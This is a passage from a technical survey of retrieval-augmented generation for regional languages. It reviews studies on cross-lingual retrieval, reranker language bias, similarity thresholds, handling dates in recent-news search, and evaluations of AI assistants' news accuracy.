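Regional training did help for African languages. In *AfriMTEB and AfriE5*, Uemura, Zhang and Adelani (2025) compiled 38 datasets covering 59 languages and adapted a multilingual E5 model to African languages. They trained it with contrastive learning, which teaches a model to place matching texts close together and unrelated ones further apart. The adapted model, AfriE5, had the best average score of the openly available models and was competitive with Google's Gemini Embedding-001. A team that wants to run every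 component itself could therefore use AfriE5 with little loss, but it should still test retrieval in its own languages because the average covers 14 tasks.

The gap in search quality between English and regional languages remains large. *AfrIFact* (2026) used parallel health claims and documents in English and ten African languages, so differences in subject matter can't explain the results. BM25 scored 0.781 in English and averaged 0.381 in the African languages, ranging from 0.223 to 0.514. The embedding models also did substantially worse in the African languages. A builder therefore can't assume that a search method will work as well in a regional language as it does in English.

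### From twenty candidates to four passages

Fetching more candidates makes it more likely that the answer is among them, but reranking a hundred instead of twenty would take about five times as much computation.

Three of the studies tried the same openly available reranker, bge-reranker-v2-m3, with different results. Alsubhi and colleagues found that it raised their average score from 71.0 to 74.2 but slightly lowered the score on Wikipedia articles about Saudi Arabia, where the first search was already good. In the Doha study, it raised BM25's MRR from 0.677 to 0.886, and further training on the dictionary raised this to 0.936.

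But *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) found that the reranker worsened the results of a strong first search, lowering ranking quality from 0.579 to 0.554 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test was close to Fanar's setup, with twenty candidates of 2,000 tokens each. A larger reranker, Qwen3 Reranker 8B, raised the score to 0.601 but cost $6.53 per 1,000 questions instead of $0.54. Some newer systems did better still for about $0.60. These tests used German and English text, so the systems could rank differently in Arabic. A builder should at least compare results with and without the reranker, and repeat the comparison after changing the embedding model.

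Fanar's last step is to drop passages that do not fit in the language model's context. Four full passages take up 8,192 tokens, which would leave no room for the question, the instructions and the answer even in a context of about 8,000 tokens. When passages are long, the model may therefore receive only the best three instead of the best four. Fanar-Sadiq, which uses a newer model with a longer context, passes on up to twelve by default.

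### Setting the similarity threshold

A search for the twenty nearest passages always returns twenty, even if the collection contains nothing on the subject. A similarity threshold lets the system return fewer, or none.

Suppose a builder has 100 test questions that the collection can answer and 100 that it can't. At a threshold of 0.3, the search might keep the right passage for 95 of the answerable questions but also return something for 60 of the others. At 0.5, the figures might be 80 and 20. The higher threshold might suit a service that gives religious rulings, while the lower one might suit a library catalogue, whose users can ignore a poor result.

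Fanar-Sadiq requires a minimum cosine similarity of 0.3 for its document search and 0.2 for looking up prayers. The lower threshold is less risky for prayers because a language model then checks up to five candidates and can reject them all. These values may not suit another system, because different embedding models produce different ranges of similarity. A passage can also score well above any sensible threshold without containing the answer.

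### What the Doha dictionary added

In the Doha study, Eltanbouly and Rashwani tested whether a good regional collection could help Arabic models explain the vocabulary of the Qur'an and hadith. They used Fanar and ALLaM, a Saudi model, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison. A small classifier identified the information each question required, such as a word's meaning or the date of a quotation. BM25 and the specially trained reranker found the entries, and the system gave the model only the relevant fields.

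The main test had 1,000 questions about meaning. Gemini scored each answer from 0 to 100%, and the table shows the averages.

| Model | Without the dictionary | With the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Fanar | 54% | 89% |
| ALLaM | 57% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 96% |

With the dictionary, Fanar scored slightly higher than Gemini did without it. On a wider set of 2,000 questions, which also covered authors, sources, dates and parts of speech, Fanar and ALLaM each scored 87% in their best setup. Adding worked examples to the prompts lowered ALLaM's score on the meaning questions to 78%, probably because the prompts became too long for it.

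To check Gemini's marking, a person independently scored 200 of the answers. The two scores were identical in 83% of cases, and the weighted kappa was 0.87. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, and the weighted version penalises large differences more than small ones. The agreement is strong, but it is based on only one human marker. Gemini also marked its own answers, which is a reason to treat its scores more cautiously than those of the Arabic models.

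Answers to these questions were easier to find than answers to real users' questions would be. The researchers generated the questions from the dictionary with templates, so the answer was in the collection and the question usually contained the word to look up. The gain of about 30 points therefore shows what retrieval can add under favourable conditions. A student asking about a half-remembered word in dialect would probably get less help.

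Most of the remaining errors involved words that differ only in their diacritics, or phrases that share a word. When asked for the part of speech of the noun *rāz*, both models described the verb *rāza*, which looks the same without diacritics. When asked to explain *sakhāwa* in a hadith about taking money with a generous spirit, ALLaM instead defined a longer phrase that contains the word and means "to turn away from something".

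Removing diacritics when preparing the text may contribute to these mistakes. It helps the search find the right entry, but it also brings in entries for other words with the same letters. The model receives the original diacritics but does not always tell the entries apart. If the user has typed diacritics, the system could use them after the search to rank exact matches first. Eltanbouly and Rashwani did not test this, and it would not help with the many questions typed without diacritics.

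## Using local and English sources together

A user in Santiago who asks about a municipal by-law needs Chilean text, but the best evidence on a rare drug interaction may exist only in English. Searching only local-language text can also leave a system with few sources, since Arabic, for example, makes up a very small part of the web. Many regional systems therefore search English text as well. They then have to match a question in one language with passages in another, and rank passages in different languages against each other.

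### Three ways to search across languages

Translating the question into English takes the least computation, because a question is only a sentence or so long. But a short question gives the translator little context. In Portugal a *propina* is a university tuition fee, while in Brazil it is a bribe, so a translator trained mostly on Brazilian text could turn a question about fees in Lisbon into one about corruption. Translation can also garble local names that would have matched a document exactly.

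Translating the documents gives the translator more context than translating the questions, but it costs far more. At the same price per word, translating a collection of 1.5 million words costs as much as translating 100,000 fifteen-word questions, and the builder has to translate every new document too. Translation mistakes also end up in the evidence. If the translator renders both *zakat* and *sadaqa* (voluntary giving) as "charity", the text given to the model no longer shows which one is obligatory. Some systems translate only the retrieved passages, which is cheaper but can't recover a passage that the search missed.

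A multilingual embedding model avoids translation by placing texts from all languages in one space, so that a Spanish question lies close to an English passage with the same meaning. The system embeds each document once, as it would for a single language. The typical error is to rank passages in one language above more relevant passages in another.

Earlier studies reach different conclusions about which method works best. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which a shared embedding space beat translation and another in which translating everything into English worked well. In a third, translating everything into English failed when the translation system was weak.

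In *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on about 2,700 general-knowledge questions from MKQA, a benchmark that professional translators made from English questions. The systems searched Wikipedia in English and in the user's language. The score is the share of three-character sequences in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. For example, if the reference answer is "Chile", which contains *Chi*, *hil* and *ile*, an answer of "Chili" scores two-thirds.

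The table gives results for Qwen3-235B, one of the three models tested. The averages cover seven languages and leave out English, which the published averages include for some methods but not for others.

| Method | Arabic | Average | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, shared embedding space | 47.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 |
| Same search, passages translated into English | 44.0 | 47.0 | 1.3 |
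| Same search, passages translated into the question's language and rewritten | 42.7 | 46.2 | 3.8 |
| Question translated into English | 55.1 | 58.8 | 1.2 |
| DELTA (both versions of the question) | 62.6 | 62.7 | 1.1 |

Translating the question helped most languages, though it lowered the Spanish score from 63.8 to 61.9. Translating the passages lowered the average. The timings may leave out the translation step, since translating passages into English appears to take no longer than leaving them untranslated.

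Park and colleagues developed DELTA, which puts the original question, its English translation, and important names in both languages into one query. If the question seems tied to a local culture, DELTA repeats the local wording up to three times to give it more weight. DELTA found the right passage for 1,235 of 16,828 questions where the English translation alone had missed it.

DELTA's scores look suspiciously even, however. They lie between 62.4 and 63.3 in all seven languages, while the scores for the original questions range from 37.5 to 63.8. This may be because the model often answered in English and the scoring compared those answers with English references. Builders who try the method should check the language of the answers as well as their accuracy.

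### Arabic and English documents in one collection

Amiraz and colleagues studied collections that mix Arabic and English, where each answer exists in only one of the two languages. They wanted to imitate a company's internal documents, so they used two specialised public websites from the United Arab Emirates. One contains 390 laws and the other the foreign ministry's travel advice. Both sites publish every document in Arabic and English, and the researchers randomly kept one version of each. A language model then generated about 1,600 questions on the laws and 2,000 on travel, each in a randomly chosen language. Because the choice was random, neither language had better content.

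The system retrieved twenty passages, reranked them and gave the best five to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. An LLM judged whether a retrieved passage contained the answer and whether the final answer was correct. The table shows the percentages for the laws with two embedding models, BGE-M3 and Multilingual-E5-large.

| Question | Document | BGE-M3: passage found | BGE-M3: correct answer | E5: passage found | E5: correct answer |
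|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92 | 67 | 88 | 67 |
| Arabic | English | 89 | 68 | 51 | 38 |
| English | Arabic | 56 | 30 | 41 | 22 |
| English | English | 86 | 68 | 88 | 70 |

E5 missed many answers whenever the question and the document were in different languages. BGE-M3 did badly only on English questions about Arabic documents. Results on the travel questions were similar, but BGE-M3's loss was smaller, and it found 79% of the Arabic answers to English questions.

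Most of the difference in accuracy between the two embedding models, BGE-M3 and E5, came from the first search. Across all the law questions, BGE-M3 found the answer 82% of the time. The reranker kept it in 89% of those cases, and the language model then answered 79% of the questions correctly when the answer had been kept. Multiplying the three rates gives 58%, close to the measured 60%. With E5, the first search found the answer only 67% of the time, the other two rates hardly changed, and overall accuracy dropped to 50%.

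Amiraz and colleagues then restricted the search to the language that contained the answer. Retrieval became almost equally good for all four combinations, so both models could match a question with a document in the other language. They failed when they had to rank Arabic and English passages against each other.

Suppose the answer to an English question is in an Arabic passage with a similarity score of 0.70, the highest of any Arabic passage. If twenty English passages about related laws score 0.72, they fill the candidate list and leave out the Arabic passage. Taking the ten best passages from each language would keep it.

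Amiraz and colleagues tested an equal split of the twenty places between languages. It raised the share of answers found by about 3 to 5 percentage points with BGE-M3 and about 20 with E5, without significantly harming results for questions in the same language as the document. This method suits two languages of roughly equal importance. With five languages, each would get only four places, and a language with very few documents would get as many places as one with millions. The researchers leave these cases open.

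In the published version, Amiraz and colleagues also report substantial improvements from translating the question. But in a mixed collection, a system that searched with BGE-M3 using only the English translation of an Arabic question would move from the best row of the table to the worst for any answer in an Arabic law. It would be safer to search the English text with the translation and the Arabic text with the original question.

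### Language bias in reranking

Even if the candidate list is balanced, the reranker still has to compare passages across languages. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested this step with MKQA questions in 13 languages. BGE-M3 retrieved fifty passages from Wikipedia in all 13 languages, and a reranker chose five. With the widely used bge-reranker-v2-m3, English and the question's language together supplied around 60% of the chosen passages in the paper's analysis, though the figure in its introduction is above 70%. An even choice among 13 languages would give any two about 15%.

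To estimate how much language bias in reranking lowers scores, Wang and colleagues grouped the same fifty candidate passages by language. They had the model answer separately from the best passages in each language and kept the highest-scoring answer. This raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 48.9 to 63.6 and its Arabic score from 32.7 to 53.6. They conclude that this bias is a primary bottleneck.

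That conclusion goes too far, because the comparison gives the model up to thirteen attempts and uses the reference answer to pick the best one. This would raise the score even if the reranker had no language bias. One of the paper's examples also looks more like poor judgment of relevance than language bias. For an English question about who plays the blue lady in the film *The Fifth Element*, the reranker put five unhelpful passages first, in Spanish, English, Italian, Russian and Chinese, and ranked the German passage with the answer tenth.

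Their remedy, LAURA, retrains the reranker on passages that helped several models answer correctly, whatever language the passages were in. By one standard measure, this more than halved the distance between the BGE reranker's mix of languages and the mix that produced the best answers. The average score with Llama rose by only one point, from 48.9 to 49.9. Arabic gained half a point, and Korean lost slightly more than that. Such a small gain from removing so much of the language bias suggests that the bias does not explain most of the 15-point gap.

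Some of the apparent bias may also reflect what the collection contains. Park and colleagues traced the evidence for the MKQA questions and found 73.3% of it in English Wikipedia and only 0.6% in Arabic. If these figures were accurate, even a perfect reranker would choose mostly English passages. But they probably miss many Arabic pages that contain the answer, because the evidence labels were made for English Wikipedia.

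Park and colleagues also tried to estimate how much preference remains after allowing for such differences. They studied retrievers, and used a regression to predict each one's preference for a language from features of the collection. These include how much text and evidence exist in the language, and how many questions concern its region. They then calculated:

adjusted preference = measured preference − predicted preference + average preference

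The table shows the scores before and after the adjustment for three question languages. A higher score means a stronger tendency to retrieve documents in that language.

| Question | Own language, before | Own language, after | English, before | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 45.8 | 50.6 | 45.4 | 38.7 |
| Portuguese | 39.8 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 40.6 |
| Spanish | 41.3 | 38.2 | 47.4 | 40.7 |

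They conclude that retrievers mainly favour the question's own language, and that the preference for English arises largely because more of the evidence is in English. The Chinese and Portuguese results fit this, but English stayed ahead of the question's language for Spanish, French and Italian. Because English has both the most text and the most evidence, the regression could also attribute a real preference for English to the makeup of the collection.

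The UAE experiment gives clearer evidence because the researchers assigned the document languages at random. It still showed large losses across languages, so the contents of the collection can't explain all of the bias. A builder can repeat the test on any documents that exist in two languages.

### Which documents models cite

The language of a document can also affect whether the model cites it. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) gave six open models an English question, a set of relevant documents and a sentence from an answer, and asked for the number of the document that supported the sentence. They had verified the correct source for each of 792 sentences. They then translated that document and left the others in English.

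The table shows how often three of the models gave the correct number, as a percentage, for four languages of the cited document.

| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 62.6 | 51.9 | 47.6 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.2 | 80.2 | 78.4 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9 | 76.0 | 67.3 | 67.3 |

All six models did best with English documents. The drop with other languages was largest when the document was in the middle of the prompt, so a builder could try putting local-language passages at the beginning or end. Gemma 3 is also the base of the current Fanar model, though Fanar's further training in Arabic may have narrowed its gap between Arabic and English.

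A second experiment tested whether language can outweigh relevance. For each of 231 English questions, models saw one relevant and one irrelevant passage. When the relevant passage was in another language and the irrelevant one was in English, models chose the correct citation less often than when both were in English. When the researchers swapped the languages, models chose correctly more often. Some models therefore cited an irrelevant English passage instead of a relevant one in another language.

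Ki and colleagues interpret this as a preference, but weaker comprehension could produce the same results. A model that reads Swahili poorly will have trouble recognising that a Swahili document supports a sentence. Machine translation quality did not explain the differences between languages.

The pattern changed when the researchers translated the questions too. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the correct document was in the question's language and the others were in English. This is encouraging for regional systems because most of their questions are in the local language. It also suggests that models can pick out a document more easily when its language differs from the rest, which may not help when several of the documents are in the local language.

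### Answers in the wrong language

A model that reads English evidence may answer in English even though the user asked in Arabic. *MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B on questions in 12 languages, each given with a passage that contained the answer, either in English or in the question's language. For questions in languages other than English, the English passage substantially lowered both accuracy and the share of answers in the user's language.

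These two drops overlap because the accuracy measure required an exact match, so a correct answer in English would count as wrong if the reference was in Arabic. Amiraz and colleagues used a judge that compared meaning, and with BGE-M3 their system answered Arabic questions about the laws about equally well from English and Arabic documents (68% and 67%). They firmly instructed the model to answer in the question's language and to write names in its alphabet. The larger model and the stricter instruction may both have helped, but the judge could also have accepted some answers in English.

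A model can answer in the wrong language even without foreign-language evidence. Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that Qwen3-8B answered MKQA questions in the user's language only 66.8% of the time without retrieval. Ordinary retrieval raised this to 74.2%, and training on example questions with retrieved documents raised it to 93.4%. Builders should therefore measure the answer language with and without retrieval before attributing wrong-language answers to retrieval.

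### Training a model to search in several languages

Qi and colleagues trained models to decide when to search in another language. In their method, LCRL, the model first searches text in the question's language. If it judges the results insufficient, it next searches all the other languages at once, and any further search uses English. For a Spanish question about the siege of Chillán, the model would search Spanish text first and could stop there if it found the answer.

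The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A common version compares the score of each attempt with the average for several attempts at the same question. LCRL groups attempts at the same question in different languages. If the model scores 0.9 in English, 0.6 in French and 0.3 in Arabic, the average is 0.6. Training then reinforces the steps that led to the English answer and discourages those that led to the Arabic one.

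The score is the three-character measure that Park and colleagues used, minus a penalty when wrong answers in a group resemble each other. The penalty is meant to keep the model from making the same mistake in every language. The published settings limit the penalty to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the penalty nevertheless lowered the smallest model's average from 57.0 to 42.2, a surprisingly large effect that other researchers should try to reproduce.

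On MKQA, LCRL raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 34.8 with ordinary retrieval to 63.2, and 99.4% of its answers were in the user's language. A version with the same search order but standard reinforcement learning reached 50.8, so both the searching and the grouping by language seem to matter. Training rewarded the same measure used in the test, which could inflate the gain. However, a separate measure based on matching the answer's exact words also rose, from 27.6% to 47.6%.

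The method performed worse in some languages it was not trained on. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores on another benchmark, XOR-TyDi QA, whose training set included Arabic but not Bengali or Telugu.

| Language | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | LCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 29.1 | 41.1 | 59.1 |
| Bengali | 17.8 | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| Telugu | 16.7 | 11.3 | 11.0 |

In Bengali and Telugu, the model did better from memory than with either kind of search. Lack of training in a language doesn't fully explain this, because LCRL made large gains in Spanish and Portuguese on MKQA without training on either language. Poor retrieval may be responsible, but the benchmarks have no labels showing which passages are relevant, so Qi and colleagues could not tell whether the searches found bad results or the model used good results poorly.

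LCRL also had no clear advantage over other methods when its training questions were all in one language. A team building a model for one country would therefore need its training questions in several languages, and could translate them.

### A bias to remove or a reader's wish

Ki and colleagues treat language preference as a harm because it can hide non-English sources even when they are more relevant. Wang and colleagues likewise want rerankers to ignore language and choose whichever passages help the model answer correctly. This view is most convincing when the evidence exists in only one language. A user who asks about a UAE law needs the passage that states it, even if the question is in English and the passage is in Arabic.

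Jang and colleagues argue that a preference for the user's language is often legitimate, since people want sources they can read and check. If the same information exists in Arabic and English, the Arabic page will usually serve an Arabic speaker better. They tested 33 retrievers on collections that contain the same passages in several languages, and measured how often each one ranked the version in the question's language above its translations.

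They report that better retrievers tend to do this less often. That is partly because their measure of retrieval quality counts every translation as a relevant passage. A retriever that returns the Spanish version but leaves out eleven translations gets a low score, even though a Spanish speaker has everything they need.

The results for the two embedding models in the UAE study show what supporters of each view would favour. The middle column covers passages that exist in 12 languages, and the last column covers laws that exist only in the language the user did not use.

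| Embedding model | Right passage in the user's language ranked first | Answer found in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 60.5% | 72% |
| Multilingual-E5-large | 93.5% | 46% |

E5 would suit a public encyclopedia with parallel editions, while BGE-M3 would suit a ministry whose documents each exist in only one language. A builder can also get much of the benefit of both by searching first and choosing sources afterwards. The system would search each language separately, so that no language crowds out the others, and would prefer the user's language only among passages that support the same answer. If the only good source is in English, the system could cite it and add a labeled translation of the relevant sentence.

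Neither approach suits everyone. Jang and colleagues note that bilingual users may want the best source regardless of language. Where local and English accounts disagree, a system that shows only one hides the disagreement.

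## Supplying facts newer than the training data

Sources can also disagree because some are out of date. A ministry's website may still profile a minister months after they have left, while newspapers name the successor. To answer questions about recent events, a system has to find new text and work out which text is still accurate.

### From a question to a dated answer

Fanar's classifier sends questions about recent events to a web search component that Abbas and colleagues call Recency RAG. In the first version, the 9-billion-parameter model wrote the search query. The same model then summarised results from selected verified websites in an answer that included the source.

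Dates matter at each of these steps, beginning with the classifier. Some questions contain an explicit time, such as "in March 2024", and others an implicit one, such as "since the last election". *A Question Answering Dataset for Temporal-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds among 5,176 Chinese questions built from over 300,000 news articles. But "Who is the health minister?" has no time expression, and its answer can change overnight. A classifier therefore has to learn to recognize subjects that change, such as offices, prices and laws, as well as words like "today".

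A language model can rewrite "last month" in a question as "November 2026" only if the prompt contains today's date. Ersoy and colleagues trained Fanar to call a tool for recent news whose only field is the question, so any date has to be part of the question. A separate field for a date range would let the search engine filter its results by date.

The model can put outdated knowledge into its search query. If it looks for the current minister by searching for a former minister's name, it will mostly find old pages. Searching for the title of the office is safer.

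The system then reads the dates of the results. A page can have a publication date, a later modification date and dates in its text for the events it describes. The modification date may reflect only a new page layout. Date formats also vary by region. For example, 03/04/2026 means 3 April in Chile but 4 March in the United States. In Arabic, July is *yūliyū* in Egypt, *tammūz* in Lebanon and *juwīliya* in Tunisia, so software that recognizes only one set of names will miss some dates.

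After choosing among the versions, the system should put the date in the answer. "Luis Vera, who took office on 12 November 2026" is easier to check than "the current minister is Luis Vera", and a user who reads it months later can tell that it may be old.

### Why similarity picks the outdated page

Luis Vera is an invented minister who replaced the equally invented Ana Rojas. Suppose a user asks on 5 December 2026 who the health minister is, and the search returns three pages:

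| Page | Date | Content | Similarity | Score with date rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry profile | 10 March 2025 | "Ana Rojas is the minister of health" | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Report on a cabinet reshuffle | 12 November 2026 | Vera replaces Rojas | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Report on a hospital strike | 2 December 2026 | Criticism from Rojas, "the former minister" | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Ranking by similarity alone puts the outdated profile first because it matches the question almost word for word. The reshuffle report covers several ministries, so its embedding is further from the question's. The similarity score doesn't account for the 20 months between the two pages.

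A simple date rule lowers the score of older pages:

score = similarity × 2^(−age / *h*)

Here *h* is the half-life, the age at which a page's score falls by half. With a half-life of 180 days, the 635-day-old profile scores 0.91 × 2^(−635/180) = 0.08. The 23-day-old reshuffle report keeps most of its score, so it now comes first.

The result depends on the half-life. At 30 days, the strike report would score 0.60 and the reshuffle report 0.46. The newest page would then come first, although it doesn't name the new minister and a model might take the old minister's name from it. Giving the model several pages with their dates reduces this risk.

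The date rule also can't help if old profiles and interviews fill the candidate list and leave no room for the reshuffle report. One remedy is to run a second search limited to the past two months and add its results to those of the first.

### When the newest page is the wrong choice

Suppose the user asks who was health minister when a hospital opened in June 2025. The correct answer is Rojas, but the rule above would still favour the pages from November and December 2026. The system should instead measure how far each page's date is from the date in the question. If the similarities stay the same and the hospital opened on 15 June, the old profile scores 0.63 and the reshuffle report 0.11.

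An article from 2026 may give a good account of events in 2025, so distance from the publication date still isn't quite the right measure. *TimelyRAG* (2026) treats the time of the question, the time a document entered the database and the time of the events as separate signals. Its method ranks documents by relevance and by how well their times fit the question, with a fallback for documents whose event dates are incomplete.

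The newest page can give the wrong answer even to a question about the present. If a tax office announces on 1 December that the sales tax will rise from 19% to 20% on 1 January, a user who asks on 5 December for the current rate needs the older figure. For laws and taxes, the system should therefore choose the latest version already in force on the date in question. To do this, it needs an effective date for each version, which it has to extract from the text or get from an official database.

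### What 22 broadcasters found

General-purpose AI assistants make mistakes with dates even when they can search the web. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They used 30 shared questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and some added questions about local news.

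The percentages below come from the 2,709 answers to the common questions. The Finnish broadcaster tested two languages, so there are 23 sets of results. The last two columns show how widely the results varied between sets.

| Significant problem | All answers | Lowest set | Highest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8% | 40% |
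| Missing context | 14% | 4% | 24% |

Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing problem, with significant faults in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the others. The test may have contributed, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and Gemini often named the broadcaster without linking to any of its articles. The rate of accuracy faults hardly differed between assistants, at 18% to 22%.

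Outdated information was among the most common accuracy faults. Three assistants named Francis as Pope more than a month after his death, and one, Copilot, gave the date of his death in the same answer. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office. When asked in Portuguese who had won the legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 elections and left out the vote held a month before the question.

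Some of these errors began with old sources. In a BBC evaluation, Copilot cited a 2006 article for its claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. In other cases, the model misread a current source. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's second term as a possibility while citing a White House page that contained the correct information. A date rule in the search would help only with the first kind of error.

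The researchers warn against ranking languages by these results, since each set has only about 120 answers. Chance alone could plausibly move a set's result about 9 percentage points either way from the 45% average, which is too little to explain the range from 26% to 67%. Differences in how strictly the journalists marked and in how much news is available in each language could explain part of that range.

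Links give a more objective comparison because software can count them. Answers in English were more likely to include at least one direct link than answers across all the languages. The Georgian broadcaster also reported that most answers relied on English-language summaries, despite the request to use its own site. A regional system that relies on a general web search could have the same problem.

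In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier test in December 2024 to 37% in the later round, and the share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the questions differed and the first round used paid versions of some assistants. All four companies have had time to release better models since, so the later percentages describe the assistants of mid-2025 and may not apply to today's.

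The EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) quotes EBU and BBC executives but includes no reply from the four companies. The organisers said they were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures, which suggests that no later round had appeared by then.

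The study did not test any regional model, so its error rates don't apply to Fanar or Latam-GPT. Regional models with web search probably make errors for the same reasons, since they also have to recognise old pages and read new ones correctly.

### Choosing where to search for news

A builder can get recent text from a live web search, a news index their team maintains, or an archive licensed from publishers.

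| | Live web search | Own news index | Licensed archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Often minutes, depending on the engine | As new as the last crawl | Depends on the contract |
| Local outlets | Many, but the engine chooses the ranking | Those the team selects, including small ones | Few, but often with paywalled and older articles |
| Cost | Rises with each query | Mostly fixed | Licence fee plus running the search |
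| Dependence on a foreign search company | High if the engine is foreign | Low | Low, but depends on publishers |

Live search is the easiest method to start with and the best for unexpected events. But it gives the search company control over which local outlets appear, and the company can change its prices or terms. Even a team that runs all its own models can lose access to recent facts if an outside search service closes.

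For a team's own index, the main decision about freshness is how often to crawl. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) measured how quickly search results change. The researchers fetched the top pages for thousands of queries, refetched them at intervals of up to seven days, and compared the main text. They used the changes to estimate a half-life for each class of question, meaning the time until half of the pages have changed. The last column follows from these half-lives.

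| Class of question | Estimated half-life | Pages unchanged after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing | 3 hours | 0.4% |
| Medium | 15 hours | 33% |
| Slow | 16 days | 96% |
| Timeless | 22 days | 97% |

A daily crawl would therefore suit slow subjects such as legislation but not election results. But the half-lives are only a rough guide. In the measurements, 477 pages had changed after one hour and 699 after a day, so many pages change almost constantly while others stay the same all day. A page can also change without its facts changing, as the 22-day half-life for timeless questions shows.

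Whether live search or a self-built index is cheaper depends on traffic. If a search company charged $5 per 1,000 queries and crawling 200 local outlets cost $2,000 a month, the two would cost the same at 400,000 queries a month. Live search would be cheaper for a service with fewer queries, though its operators might still prefer their own index for better local coverage.

Publishers can limit both live search and a team's own crawler. Many of the broadcasters in the EBU study normally block AI assistants but lifted the blocks for the test, so ordinary users may get answers based on poorer sources than the testers did. Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers to its questions were from Wikipedia. Radio-Canada's parent organisation is among the Canadian media companies suing OpenAI over copyright, which may explain why ChatGPT used so little of their news.

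A licence avoids this problem for the outlets it covers. Al Jazeera was already a data partner for the first version of Fanar. Abbas and colleagues also describe a parallel project, TokenX, which would pay publishers whenever a subscribing AI provider used their content as a source for an answer. In return, publishers would keep their pages open. Paying per use could suit small local outlets that have no staff to negotiate licences, but it requires the system to record accurately which sources it used.

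Developers can also combine the three options. A Chilean service could search its own index of national and regional newspapers first, use a licensed archive for questions about past years, and send only the remaining questions to a live web search. It could still answer most questions about local news if the search company cut off its access.

### Tests built from fresh news

A fixed set of test questions soon stops being useful for measuring search, because newer models learn the answers in training. *DRAGOn* (Chernogorskii, Averkiev and colleagues, 2025) describes a Russian benchmark that avoids this by generating new questions from recent news. Software crawls popular Russian news sites daily, and Llama 3.3 70B extracts facts as triplets of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ryan Otter, composed music for, Trigger".

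The system then discards facts that already appear in Wikidata, a public database, and a language model turns the rest into questions. Some questions need one fact, while others combine two or ask for every item in a set, such as all the projects Otter composed music for. Two small models try each question without documents, and the system removes those they can answer. After further checks of grammar, names and answers, 150 questions remain for each of four types. The correct answers stay private. Each score is tied to a numbered version of the dataset, so developers can compare systems on the same news.

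The researchers tested four embedding models, each retrieving five short passages for the language model. The results included the right document for 93.2% of questions with the weakest embedding model, FRIDA, and 96.0% with the best, Qwen3 Embedding 8B. The table gives an LLM judge's scores for the answers, from 0 to 1.

| Language model | With FRIDA | With Qwen3 Embedding 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ruadapt Qwen 32B | 0.72 | 0.82 |
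| Gemma 3 27B | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Ruadapt, a version of Qwen adapted to Russian, got the highest score from the judge with every embedding model. This is encouraging for regional models, but the score averages several qualities of an answer, so some of the lead may come from better Russian rather than better facts. On word overlap with the reference answer, Ruadapt was level with Gemma or slightly behind it.

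Better retrieval raised the scores by 0.06 to 0.10, although the share of questions for which the right document was retrieved rose by less than 3 percentage points. This may be because some questions need several articles, while the retrieval measure counts a success as soon as one appears.

People who checked samples of the questions judged 92% to 96% of the reference answers correct. However, only 76% to 80% of the questions had a single possible answer, so a system could lose points for a different but valid answer. A fact missing from Wikidata may also be obscure rather than recent, in which case the question tests coverage more than freshness.

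A rebuilt benchmark can also measure what a model knows without search. Iacobacci, Altam and colleagues (2026) generated 13,064 questions for *AraDynFact* from articles about the Middle East in a 2026 copy of Arabic Wikipedia. On the easiest short factual questions, the 9-billion-parameter Fanar model answered 34% correctly from memory, and the best of 17 models, gpt-oss-120b, reached 42%. Most encyclopedia facts are not new, so this mainly tests regional knowledge. A builder could run the same questions with and without retrieval to see how much search adds.

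These tests provide little evidence of how well a system chooses between an old answer and a new one. DRAGOn keeps only the latest version of each article, which removes some of the outdated text a real search would return. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which also generates questions from recent news, uses questions whose answers don't change because they are easier to grade.

A builder can fill this gap with a small test of local facts. The test could start with fifty public offices that changed hands in the past year, with both the old and new pages in the collection. For each office, the builder would ask who holds it now and who held it on a date before the change. A system that always picks the most similar page will tend to fail the first question, and one that always picks the newest will tend to fail the second. The offices need replacing every few months, because later models will have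 learned the current answers.

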